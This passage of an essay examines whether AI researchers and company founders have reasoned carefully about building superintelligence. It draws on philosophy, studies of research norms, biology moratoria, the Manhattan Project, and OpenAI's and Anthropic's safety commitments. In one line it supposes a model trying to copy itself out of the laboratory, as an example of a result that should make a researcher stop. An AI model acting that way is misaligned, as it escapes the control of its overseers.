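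Researchers often show how well a system performs by beating earlier systems on a standard test. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, a 2022 paper, argues that rewarding this leads later researchers to pursue the same thing, often by building larger models. As with Hinton's "little goals", this can happen without anyone involved wanting superintelligence. A student who raises a score by two points can publish a paper, get a job and teach her own students to raise scores.

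The papers don't show what their authors thought about, because space is short and specialists already know why translation is useful. The most cited papers also show what the field admired, which may differ from what most researchers cared about.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Abstracts in fields such as computer vision again stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Abstracts are even shorter than introductions, though. The data also stop at about the time ChatGPT appeared, so neither study shows what researchers have valued since then, during the public argument about extinction.

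Companies were meanwhile becoming more important. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of highly cited papers with a company author rose from 24 percent in 2008–09 to 55 percent in 2018–19. Academics still wrote most papers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that 61 percent of papers at NeurIPS in 2020 had only academic authors. Company researchers were therefore more prominent among highly cited papers than among papers in general. Publications have since become a worse guide to companies' role, because frontier laboratories keep so much of their work secret.

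The move to companies changes how a person can end up working on superintelligence without having examined the goal. An academic may get there gradually by following whatever gets published, while an employee works towards a goal her company has already chosen. Keep the Future Human concludes that researchers "are no longer in charge of the process".

### When harm is somebody else's job

Researchers who know AI can do harm may still not think preventing it is their job. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. The engineers consistently acknowledged possible harms but almost always thought someone else should deal with them.

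Whom they held responsible for harm depended on where they worked in the chain from research to finished product. One compared himself to a man who makes equipment for making pipe, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer who built translation demonstrations out of other people's software did not take full responsibility for that software, and thought the client who used his work had final responsibility for biased translations. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for the defence industry was close to the users, but programme managers dealt with them, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

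To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be stating facts about how the work was organised, not making excuses. A group can do something that none of its members has examined, without anyone deceiving themselves, when each person describes their own job accurately and nobody has the job of asking whether the whole project is a good idea.

The study was small, though, and all but one of the participants were men. It also dealt with harms such as biased translations. Frontier laboratories differ from most of these workplaces because they both build and sell their models, so their staff can less easily shift responsibility to another company, though they can still shift it to another team. *No One to Blame*, a 2026 framework of the ways nobody ends up answerable for AI, includes the dilution of responsibility among teams within one organisation. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation,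 & Prevention* describes a "nobody's fault" environment across organisations. These are plausible accounts of what can happen, but they don't show how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic think this way.

### Making researchers write about consequences

In 2020 NeurIPS tried to get researchers to think about the consequences of their work by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements and found that half were no longer than 138 words. About 10 percent effectively opted out, some by writing just "Not applicable". The figure was 25 percent for theoretical work, where the organisers had said opting out was acceptable.

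The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The lack of reflection in many academic papers therefore doesn't show that frontier laboratories were equally silent, though even a long statement is not evidence that anyone was prepared to stop.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyzes 300 of the statements. Some researchers listed only benefits, and others wrote that the effects were difficult to discuss because they depended on how people used the work. The paper also cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom spent less than two hours on their statement and saw it as a burden. Researchers also had a reason to play down harms, because the conference could reject papers on ethical grounds and its rules were unclear about whether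 a statement could count against a paper.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asks authors whether they have discussed possible negative effects. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, a 2025 review, argues that such checklists lead researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy.

Newer evidence comes from ICLR, another leading conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 flagged papers that reappeared in public after ICLR rejected them or their authors withdrew them. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17 percent) showed a change in methods or procedures, such as asking participants for consent or removing identifying details. In the 25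 review histories the study examined closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version.

This figure may understate the effect of the flags, because authors who gave up a project over one wouldn't appear among the 446. The flags also concerned matters such as privacy and fairness, so we can't infer from them how researchers would respond if someone challenged the goal of superintelligence. But they do suggest that review comes too late. By the time a reviewer sees a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments, and few people will decide at that point that they shouldn't have done the work.

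### Whether individual motives matter

On the structural view, competition would keep the work going whatever individual researchers wanted. Companies fear losing an enormous market, and governments fear a rival gaining a decisive military advantage. If one engineer or company stops, another takes over. People often use this argument to defend taking part on moral grounds, but it also implies that more thoughtful researchers would make little difference to what the field builds.

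Selection makes the prediction more plausible, because a race can start without the support of the average researcher. If all 1,000 researchers in the first example had the chance to start a company, a few of those who put the risk at 1 percent could do so, however worried the other 800 were. Others might then join the race so that those few weren't the only ones in it. Altman and Amodei don't fit this account neatly, since both thought the danger was serious. Founders' willingness to go ahead may depend less on how large they think the risk is than on how much they trust themselves to handle it.

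There is also evidence that small groups can redirect the field. A few researchers kept working on neural networks when most colleagues preferred other methods. A few people founded Anthropic, and within five years it was setting the pace for its rivals. The organisers of one conference required impact statements and got about 90 percent of its papers to say at least something about consequences, and their successors ended the requirement a year later.

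A supporter of the structural view can answer that most of these groups pushed the field towards more capable systems, as competition would have done anyway. Without Anthropic, its staff might have built much the same models for someone else, though nobody can test this. Most cases of people holding a technology back, such as the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, involved a regulator or an agreement rather than one person declining a job.

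The structural view fits replaceable engineers better than founders. DeepMind's founders had few competitors ready to take their place in 2010. A founder who now says competition leaves him no choice may be right, but he helped create that competition.

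## What considered judgement would require

A founder can own shares in his company, love the work and still have thought hard about whether anyone should build superintelligence. To tell whether he has, we need a standard that doesn't depend on whether we like his answer. Philosophers have proposed several such standards for judgements and desires in general, and each is useful here, though none is enough alone.

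### Judging without a stake

The American philosopher John Rawls called a judgement *considered* when a person makes it in conditions that favour getting it right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* lists three such conditions from his book *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The person should be able to judge well, which includes being reasonably well informed. She should be in suitable circumstances, which rules out being frightened or upset. She should also want to get the answer right, which is doubtful if she has a stake in it. Rawls wrote that we can leave aside judgements made "when we stand to gain one way or the other".

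Read literally, this would disqualify most staff at Anthropic, whose shares have made them rich. It would also disqualify critics who have built careers on the danger, and Bengio whenever he is frightened for his grandson. It would even disqualify everyone else, since superintelligence might kill any of us or cure a disease that would otherwise kill us.

But Rawls was choosing which judgements to use as evidence of a person's moral sense, not deciding who may take part in a debate. An engineer with shares in her employer can still look for similar cases in which she has nothing to gain. She might ask whether a drug company may run a trial that has a 10 percent chance of killing people who never signed up for it. If she thinks not, she has to explain why her employer is different.

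Rawls called the method for working this out *reflective equilibrium*. The engineer's judgement about the drug company suggests the principle that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it. That principle conflicts with her judgement that her laboratory may carry on. She can give up that judgement or amend the principle by adding "unless someone more reckless would do it otherwise". If she amends it, she has to try the amendment on other cases. It would also permit the drug trial if a more reckless company was planning the same one, and she may find that unacceptable. She keeps adjusting her principles and judgements until they agree.

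If a researcher only makes her existing opinions consistent, she reaches a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, which might be just a more consistent version of what everyone at her laboratory thinks. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from other fields, and be willing to change any of her beliefs. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this process.

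Norman Daniels, who developed the method further, added that a background theory should have some support independent of the moral judgements it is used to defend. Suppose the engineer defends her job by saying that AGI is inevitable, but she believes this mainly because she thinks building it is right. The claim about inevitability then adds nothing to her case. It would help if she had based it on how often governments have delayed other technologies.

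The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium gives us no reason to trust the beliefs we start with, so it could leave us with beliefs that are coherent but false. A successionist and someone who thinks all machines are evil could both reach equilibrium, for example. Defenders reply that a person who has considered the opposing arguments usually has a more credible view than one who hasn't. That seems right, but reaching equilibrium would then show that someone has thought carefully, not that their conclusions are true. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that somebody can follow it conscientiously and still arrive at principles that aren't justified.

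### Wanting to want it, and knowing the facts

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt wrote about the desires people have about their own desires. A drug addict may want the drug and also want to stop being driven by that craving. Hinton once said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", and Frankfurt would ask whether he wanted to be driven by it. A researcher who wishes she weren't driven by her curiosity, but goes to work anyway, is in something like the addict's position.

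Most researchers probably do approve of their curiosity, but they may never have examined that approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that, on accounts like Frankfurt's, such approval needn't be rational or well informed, and its origin doesn't matter. On these accounts, an addict who doesn't object to his addiction counts as governing himself. Likewise, a researcher whose friends all admire ambition may approve of her own simply because they do.

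Frankfurt was explaining when an action is truly a person's own, not when it is wise. On some more demanding rival accounts, a person governs herself only if she can respond to reasons, which in many versions means being able to change her mind when she discovers a good reason to. To apply this to a researcher, we would need to know what she would do if her main reason for the work turned out to be false.

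In 1979, Brandt's own test was whether a desire would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). He called this process *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person has to bring the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, because a smoker can know that cigarettes cause cancer without wanting to smoke any less. Bengio seems to have been in a position similar to the smoker's when he first read Russell's book.

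Vividness can also mislead. Someone who visits a children's cancer ward and then reads a table of extinction probabilities will probably remember the ward. For a fair comparison, she would have to picture the catastrophe in as much detail as the cure. Brandt's test also covers only available and relevant information, as Velleman (1988) notes, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligent system. Even if someone still has a desire after considering all the facts, he may not be entitled to act on it. A man who has vividly imagined a 10 percent chance of extinction may still want to take that risk, but other people might refuse it.

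L. A. Paul raised a different problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Suppose Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You can't know what being a vampire is like until you are one, and by then you will want different things. Paul thinks the same is true of having a child or going to war. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of the book, also titled *Transformative Experience*, she concludes that such a choice can't be rational unless you value finding out what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad.

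The Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) extends the question to technology, and asks whether we should count the preferences we have now or those we will have after becoming users. If people who live with superintelligence are glad of it, that may be because it changed what they want, as becoming a vampire did for the contented vampire.

Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that choices of Paul's kind, where a later event changes you, raise no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. One can give an outcome a rough probability and value without being able to imagine it. Extinction also isn't hard to evaluate in the way Paul describes, since we can know what we would lose without knowing what being dead is like. Paul's problem therefore mainly weakens confident claims about how good life with superintelligence would be. It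 also favours small, reversible steps, so that people can find out what a weaker system does to them before building a stronger one.

### Six working conditions

These standards are too abstract to apply directly to a person's blog post or career, but they suggest six more practical conditions that anyone could apply to a builder or a critic.

| Condition | Evidence that a person has met it |
|---|---|
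| State the goal exactly | A description precise enough for others to tell when a system has reached the goal or gone past it |
| Know the strongest opposing case | A summary of that case that its own supporters accept as fair |
| Compare the alternatives | Written reasons for preferring this course to narrower systems, delay or other work |
| Say in advance what would change one's mind | A dated record naming specific results, and a change of course if they occur |
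| Correct for one's own stake | Disclosure of the stake, and advice sought from people who don't share it |
| Consider what one owes to others who bear the risk | A justification addressed to those people, and some way for their objections to alter the plan |

An exact goal makes it possible to compare alternatives. Someone who wants to cure Alzheimer's disease may need a system that is brilliant at biology but can't run a company or write its own successor. Perhaps such a narrow system wouldn't be enough, but a person who has only thought about "AGI" can't know. Believing that AGI is inevitable can also stop people from making the comparison. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues in an interview with the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate decisions and doesn't simply happen to us. If she is right, the belief that AGI is coming anyway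 doesn't excuse people from considering the other options.

Writing down in advance what would change one's mind is important because people favour evidence for what they already believe. Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues (1986) reviewed many studies of this bias and concluded that preliminary hypotheses have "a decided advantage" in judgement. A researcher could write, "I will stop if our model tries to copy itself out of the laboratory and we can't explain why within three months." A critic could write, "I will drop my objection if an outside team can reliably find goals that we have hidden in a model on purpose." Writing "I will stop if someone proves it will kill us all" would not be enough, because nobody expects such a proof.

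An engineer's stake is harder to deal with, because she can't make her estimate unbiased just by resolving to. She has to rely on other people, preferably including some with the opposite stake. The same goes for a safety campaigner whose salary depends on donors being worried.

### Whether this kind of discipline works

The psychological evidence is encouraging but limited. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran one experiment on how people weigh new evidence about capital punishment and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In the first, they told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction. In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them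 to be fair.

This makes sense if biased people mostly think they are already being fair. Telling them to consider the opposite gives them something new to do, which telling them to be fair does not.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found something similar among experts. They studied *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard, such as the asking price when they value a used car. Listing arguments against the number weakened the effect. Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are so uncertain that a researcher may just settle near the figure her colleagues repeat. If that figure is 10 percent, she could list reasons why it might be too high and reasons why it might be too low before she gives her own.

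Time and expertise alone don't seem to improve judgement much. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in which the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgements. Asking the philosophers to reflect didn't reduce the effect, and neither did their expertise on the topics in question. If so, we learn less from knowing that someone has thought about superintelligence for ten years than from knowing whether she spent any of that time looking for reasons against her own view.

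The roughly 150 participants in the two experiments by Lord and colleagues had much less to lose than a researcher deciding whether to give up a career at a frontier laboratory. People could also consider the opposite case only to rebut it. A laboratory could test the method by asking half its recruits, chosen at random, to write the best case for turning down the job before deciding whether to accept it. It could then check whether they turned it down more often than the other half, and whether those who joined had different plans for what would make them leave.

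### Clune's statement

Clune's defence of his work is a short statement on a personal website. A reader can learn from it that he met a condition for considered judgement, but can't conclude from an omission that he failed to meet one.

He probably knows the opposing case well. He co-authored a 2024 paper in *Science* with Bengio and others on managing extreme risks from AI, and he has advised officials in the United States, Europe and Canada on the subject. "You should know that I am one of you," he tells people who are worried. But he doesn't set out their best argument or answer it, so a reader would have to go to his other work to find out what he thinks is wrong with it.

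He discloses at the start that he co-founded a company to do this work, which readers need to know. He doesn't say whether he tried to correct for any resulting bias, for instance by asking someone with no stake in the company to check his reasoning.

Clune is less clear about the goal. He writes about AI-generating algorithms, self-improving AI and artificial superintelligence, but doesn't say how capable a system he wants or when it should stop improving itself. He also doesn't compare building it now with building it later or building something narrower. He says the company will increase its safety efforts "as needed", but doesn't name a result that would make him pause or stop.

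Clune clearly cares about other people. He writes about parents saying goodbye to children with leukaemia and people watching their own parents decline with Alzheimer's, and he wants to rethink how society shares resources so that the least well-off benefit. By Brandt's standard, though, he is vivid only about the benefits. He calls the dangers "tremendous risks", "downsides" and "massive disruption", but doesn't describe anyone dying from them. He also counts among the benefits new things that we can't yet conceive of, the sort of thing Paul thinks we can't evaluate beforehand. He doesn't discuss whether the people who would share the risk have any say in it.

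In his statement, he shows knowledge and is open about his stake, but he says little about alternatives and nothing about what would change his mind. His decade of thought and sleepless nights suggest that he is sincere, but sincerity isn't one of the conditions. He could meet two more of the conditions by explaining in another paragraph why he rejected a narrower system and what would persuade him to stop.

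### Yudkowsky before and after

Yudkowsky's early record is much worse by these conditions, although he is now one of the best-known opponents of superintelligence. In 2000, aged 20, he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build it. He argued that if moral value exists, a superintelligence would probably discover what it is, and that if it doesn't, a world in which the machine kills everyone would be no worse than the present one. He concluded that he should build it in either case.

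The argument misses at least two possibilities, although it seems to cover them all. A machine might work out what is right and not care. And even if no moral truth exists independently of what people care about, people's lives might still matter to them and give others a reason not to kill them.

He had a definite goal and no large salary to protect, though he had the prospect of being the man who brought about the most important event in history. He met almost none of the other conditions. His argument made every alternative look pointless, no observation could have refuted it, and in one branch of it he dismissed the interests of everybody on Earth in a sentence. He was sincere and had certainly thought about it a great deal.

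He then reversed his position. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the decisive moment to late 2002, when he realised what his earlier plans would have done. He concluded that a superintelligence would not be good by default, and that someone would have to work out how to make it good before building it. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person.

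He gave up the plan on which he had founded an institute, which is good evidence that he could respond to reasons. He also knows the builders' case from the inside. But he published his account about six years after the event, and people misremember their old opinions. More importantly, changing one's mind once doesn't show that the new view meets the conditions.

One critic has questioned how far other people should rely on Yudkowsky's later judgement. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* grants that he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and that he developed many of the original arguments, but it gives evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. In later notes, the critic concedes that the general conclusion about deference needed to be either defended more fully or removed.

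If the criticism is right, Yudkowsky swapped one overconfident view for another that may happen to be better. Like Clune, he could answer it by naming in advance the results that would lead him to withdraw his warning. He also has an obligation to the people his advice could harm, since a long delay might deprive some of them of a cure. His arguments about the danger could be correct even if he does none of this.

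### Whether a field should have this goal

Individual researchers can meet all these conditions and still work in a field that hasn't examined its aims. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field can't properly examine the goal of AGI while researchers mean such different things by the term. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports the paper cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define it as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Two people could both say they want AGI without noticing that they want different things.

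Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe this illusion of consensus as one of six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Vague goals also lead to bad science, because researchers can present almost any result as progress. People treat the goal as purely technical, although choosing which abilities count as "intelligence" involves values. Money and luck can make a goal popular whether or not it deserves to be. Researchers put off hard decisions about what a system is for by making it general, much as programmers put off work by writing messy code that somebody has to fix later. The field leaves out most of the people and academic disciplines that its plans affect, partly because few organisations can afford the computing power.

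They recommend pursuing many specific goals at once and having a wider range of people choose them. They don't object to shared goals in principle, and mention the climate crisis as a case where strong consensus may be necessary.

One reply is that the field needs a better definition of AGI, not a different goal. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in 2023, with levels of AGI modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant that such work can avoid some of the traps, and that they can't rule out a good version. They still reject the reply because people usually want AGI as a single vision to unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and because the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it.

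If the field insists on an overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is even vaguer than AGI, and Altman, Clune and Yudkowsky would all endorse it, so it creates at least as much of an illusion of consensus. The call for specific goals is more useful, but a specific goal isn't necessarily a good one, since someone could define superintelligence clearly and still be wrong to build it.

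The advice may also not reach the people who most need it. Most academics in the field don't seem to be trying to build AGI, and the companies that are can continue without their agreement.

### Two occasions when scientists stopped

Biologists have twice examined a dangerous line of their own work before anyone was harmed. The better-known case began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with *recombinant DNA*, DNA joined from different organisms.

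In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules the following year and later relaxed them as the work came to look safer than people had feared.

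Asilomar resembles AI in that the experts who raised the alarm also wanted to do the work, and they were very unsure how large the danger was. They compared alternatives and changed their rules as evidence came in. But they could contain a bacterium by known methods, and one agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants. The genetic engineering industry hardly existed and nobody had promised investors a product, so the researchers lost little by pausing for seven months.

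The participants also narrowed the question to how to do the experiments safely, and mostly left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Scientists who hoped to get back to work decided most of this among themselves, so Asilomar does rather poorly by the standard of what they owed everyone else. An AI conference on the same model would probably discuss how to build superintelligence safely and not whether to build it.

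In December 2024, 38 scientists went further, warning in *Science* against creating *mirror life*. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth uses only one form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

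Some signatories had been working towards such organisms. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had hoped to build a mirror cell but gave up the project. Her warning, like Bengio's, is stronger evidence because it went against her own work.

The mirror-life scientists met most of the conditions. They opposed one specific thing, building a self-replicating mirror organism, and left room for research on mirror molecules that might make useful drugs. They also said they would change their minds if there were compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This shows that researchers can examine an exciting goal and drop it without being forced to.

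Mirror bacteria resemble superintelligence in that a single mistake could spread everywhere and be impossible to undo, but work on them was much easier to stop. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, no company depended on them, and mirror molecules offered much of the practical benefit without the organism. Someone who wants to follow their example in AI has to deal with companies that have already raised billions of dollars, and with benefits that may require a very capable system. Researchers have less to give up the earlier they ask the question, so 2010 would have been a much better time to ask it about AI than 2026.

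### Asking everyone else

Neither group of biologists asked the public first. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". Well over 100,000 people have signed it, including Hinton and Bengio.

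The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. These figures need some caution because the institute was campaigning for a ban, and few people will tell a pollster they want something before it is proven safe. The question also didn't ask how many years they would wait for a cancer cure. Still, a more neutral question would probably also show a large gap, which is evidence against any builder's assumption that the public supports him.

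Governments often require permission in advance for technologies that can kill bystanders in large numbers, such as nuclear power stations. An obvious objection is that no technology has ever waited for general consent. Nobody held a vote on the printing press or electricity, and if one person could veto an invention, we would have none. This is a good argument against requiring everyone to agree, but the Statement doesn't ask for that. People could also mostly avoid early electricity by not having it in the house, whereas nobody could opt out of being killed by a superintelligence.

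Rawls's later work suggests how very different people could give or refuse that permission. He hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies could support the same political principles for their own reasons, which he called an *overlapping consensus*. The people who signed the Statement are a little like those citizens. They include Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden, and the two presumably don't share a theory of justice. Those who want to build superintelligence could look for a similar agreement on their side, and we would learn more from it than from another poll.

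Consent is a problem for critics too. A woman with a fatal disease hasn't agreed to a ten-year delay, just as her healthy neighbour hasn't agreed to the risk of extinction. Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them, so the two cases aren't quite equal, but critics still owe the sick woman an explanation. A legislature could hear from both people before licensing the largest projects. That would be a rough kind of consent, though people in other countries would have no vote.

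## Whether stated reasons govern conduct

A researcher can give excellent reasons for her work and still be acting on different ones. One way to find out is to see what she does when a reason she has given stops applying. If she was acting on that reason, she should change course, or at least consider it. She may have other reasons to continue, but the old one no longer explains why she does.

To use this test on someone, we need to know what reason they gave while it still applied, when they learned it no longer did, and what they did then. For example, many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb joined because Germany might build one first, and by May 1945 that reason had disappeared.

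### Los Alamos without a German bomb

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat moved to Liverpool in 1939, a few months before Germany invaded his country. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes his later account of how he "worked out a rationale" for research on the bomb. He convinced himself that only the threat of retaliation in kind would deter Germany from using such a weapon, and he never imagined that his own side would drop it.

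Rotblat's reasoning sounds a little like that of a man looking for permission, but he did leave when his reason for working on the bomb no longer applied. *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from an essay he published in 1985, describes his year at Los Alamos. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

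Rotblat also recorded why other scientists who had feared a German bomb stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. They thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Oppenheimer later described scientists in general as working this way. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists were a minority with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide how to use the work.

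The argument about Japan was a new reason for building the bomb, and possibly a good one, so people who gave it had at least noticed that the old reason no longer applied. Curiosity and career fears explain why a physicist stayed, but they don't justify making the weapon.

Richard Feynman joined the Manhattan Project in his twenties because he saw nothing to stop the Germans from building an atomic bomb if the Americans could. In a 1981 BBC interview, printed as *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, he said that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral. He explained that once you decide to do a project, you keep working to make it succeed.

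Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat had worked, did think about it. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) quotes him remembering a "pretty intense discussion" of why they were still making a bomb when the war was virtually won. He had thought they were fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". But he stayed, as Feynman did, so the test can't distinguish someone who thought again from someone who didn't, though it can show that neither needed a particular reason to keep working.

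### What forty years did to the story

Feynman was speaking 36 years after the event, and Rotblat was writing 40 years after it. By then Rotblat had spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, and an account of leaving purely on principle suited that work. Rotblat (1985) himself warns at the start of *Leaving the bomb project* that he has left out personal matters, and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant".

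Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances of Rotblat's departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account", though "no less noble". Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports Brown's argument that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. He was still a Polish citizen and had refused to become British or American. In December 1944, Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see their old boss, a known Communist. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify the dispute by removing everyone who wasn't British. Rotblat's wife was also still in occupied Poland.

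The timing also raises a question, because Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner with Groves, as the historian Stan Norris points out in a comment on Wellerstein's post. Another reader replied with a 1998 interview in which Rotblat said he had realised soon after arriving that Germany was unlikely to succeed, because even the Americans were finding it so hard. But he said he couldn't rule out a German shortcut, so he carried on unhappily. That was a fair reason to wait, since even a small chance of a Nazi bomb was worth guarding against. He also said he asked to leave within days of hearing from Chadwick that the Germans weren't working on one. If his memory was right, that timing is good evidence that the German threat had kept him there, though it doesn't rule out Brown's explanation.

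Documents from 1944 wouldn't necessarily show why Rotblat left. Security officers had wrongly suspected him of spying, and even after their evidence was discredited, they insisted that he hide his reason for leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife. A historian who trusted only the records of the time might conclude that he left because of her. The cover story may also have been partly true, since he presumably was worried about her.

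Feynman's account is easier to believe because it makes him look bad, but hindsight can distort confessions too. Hiroshima made him so gloomy that he thought it pointless to build bridges, and someone who feels that way may remember himself as more thoughtless than he was. Japan was still fighting when Germany surrendered, so he might have had a reason to continue that he later forgot. He also lost his wife at about that time and had other things on his mind. Wilson was careful about this problem and expressed only a wish, saying that he "would like to think now" that he would have stopped, thought it over and walked away.

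### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

AI companies have published some of their reasons in advance, so we depend less on anyone's memory. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

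A founder who builds only as a safeguard should welcome roughly this kind of handover, and OpenAI promised it in writing. The company also used the promise to reassure people. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such help, because former OpenAI staff founded it to take safety more seriously. But OpenAI can reasonably say that the clause doesn't apply. The clause requires the rival to be careful enough, close enough to AGI and ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI decides whether a rival meets those conditions. The two companies are so close that neither has to admit being behind. Continuing to compete therefore isn't a clear breach of the promise. But the clause could never take effect if each laboratory sincerely believed that it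 was the most careful or was about to take the lead.

OpenAI has also stopped repeating its commitment to step aside for a rival. In April 2026 the company published new principles, Altman (2026), *Our principles*, which begin with the prosperity AI could bring and the danger of power ending up in few hands. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new document doesn't mention the commitment, and notes that OpenAI is a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* also reports a shift in focus since 2018 and highlights how strongly the company now emphasises economic benefits.

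Leaving the promise out of a new document didn't by itself withdraw it, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. A short statement of principles also can't repeat everything. But the promise concerns the final stage before AGI, so it matters most when that stage is near. OpenAI could clear up the doubt by saying whether the clause still binds it and what a rival would have to show to qualify.

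### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments for handling catastrophic risks. If a model became capable of helping people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures can't keep up. Anthropic thus came close to stating in advance what would make it stop, which is one of the conditions for a considered judgement.

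Version 3.0 of the policy, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place. But Anthropic turned some stricter ones, including a high standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons, the first being that the danger thresholds were much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

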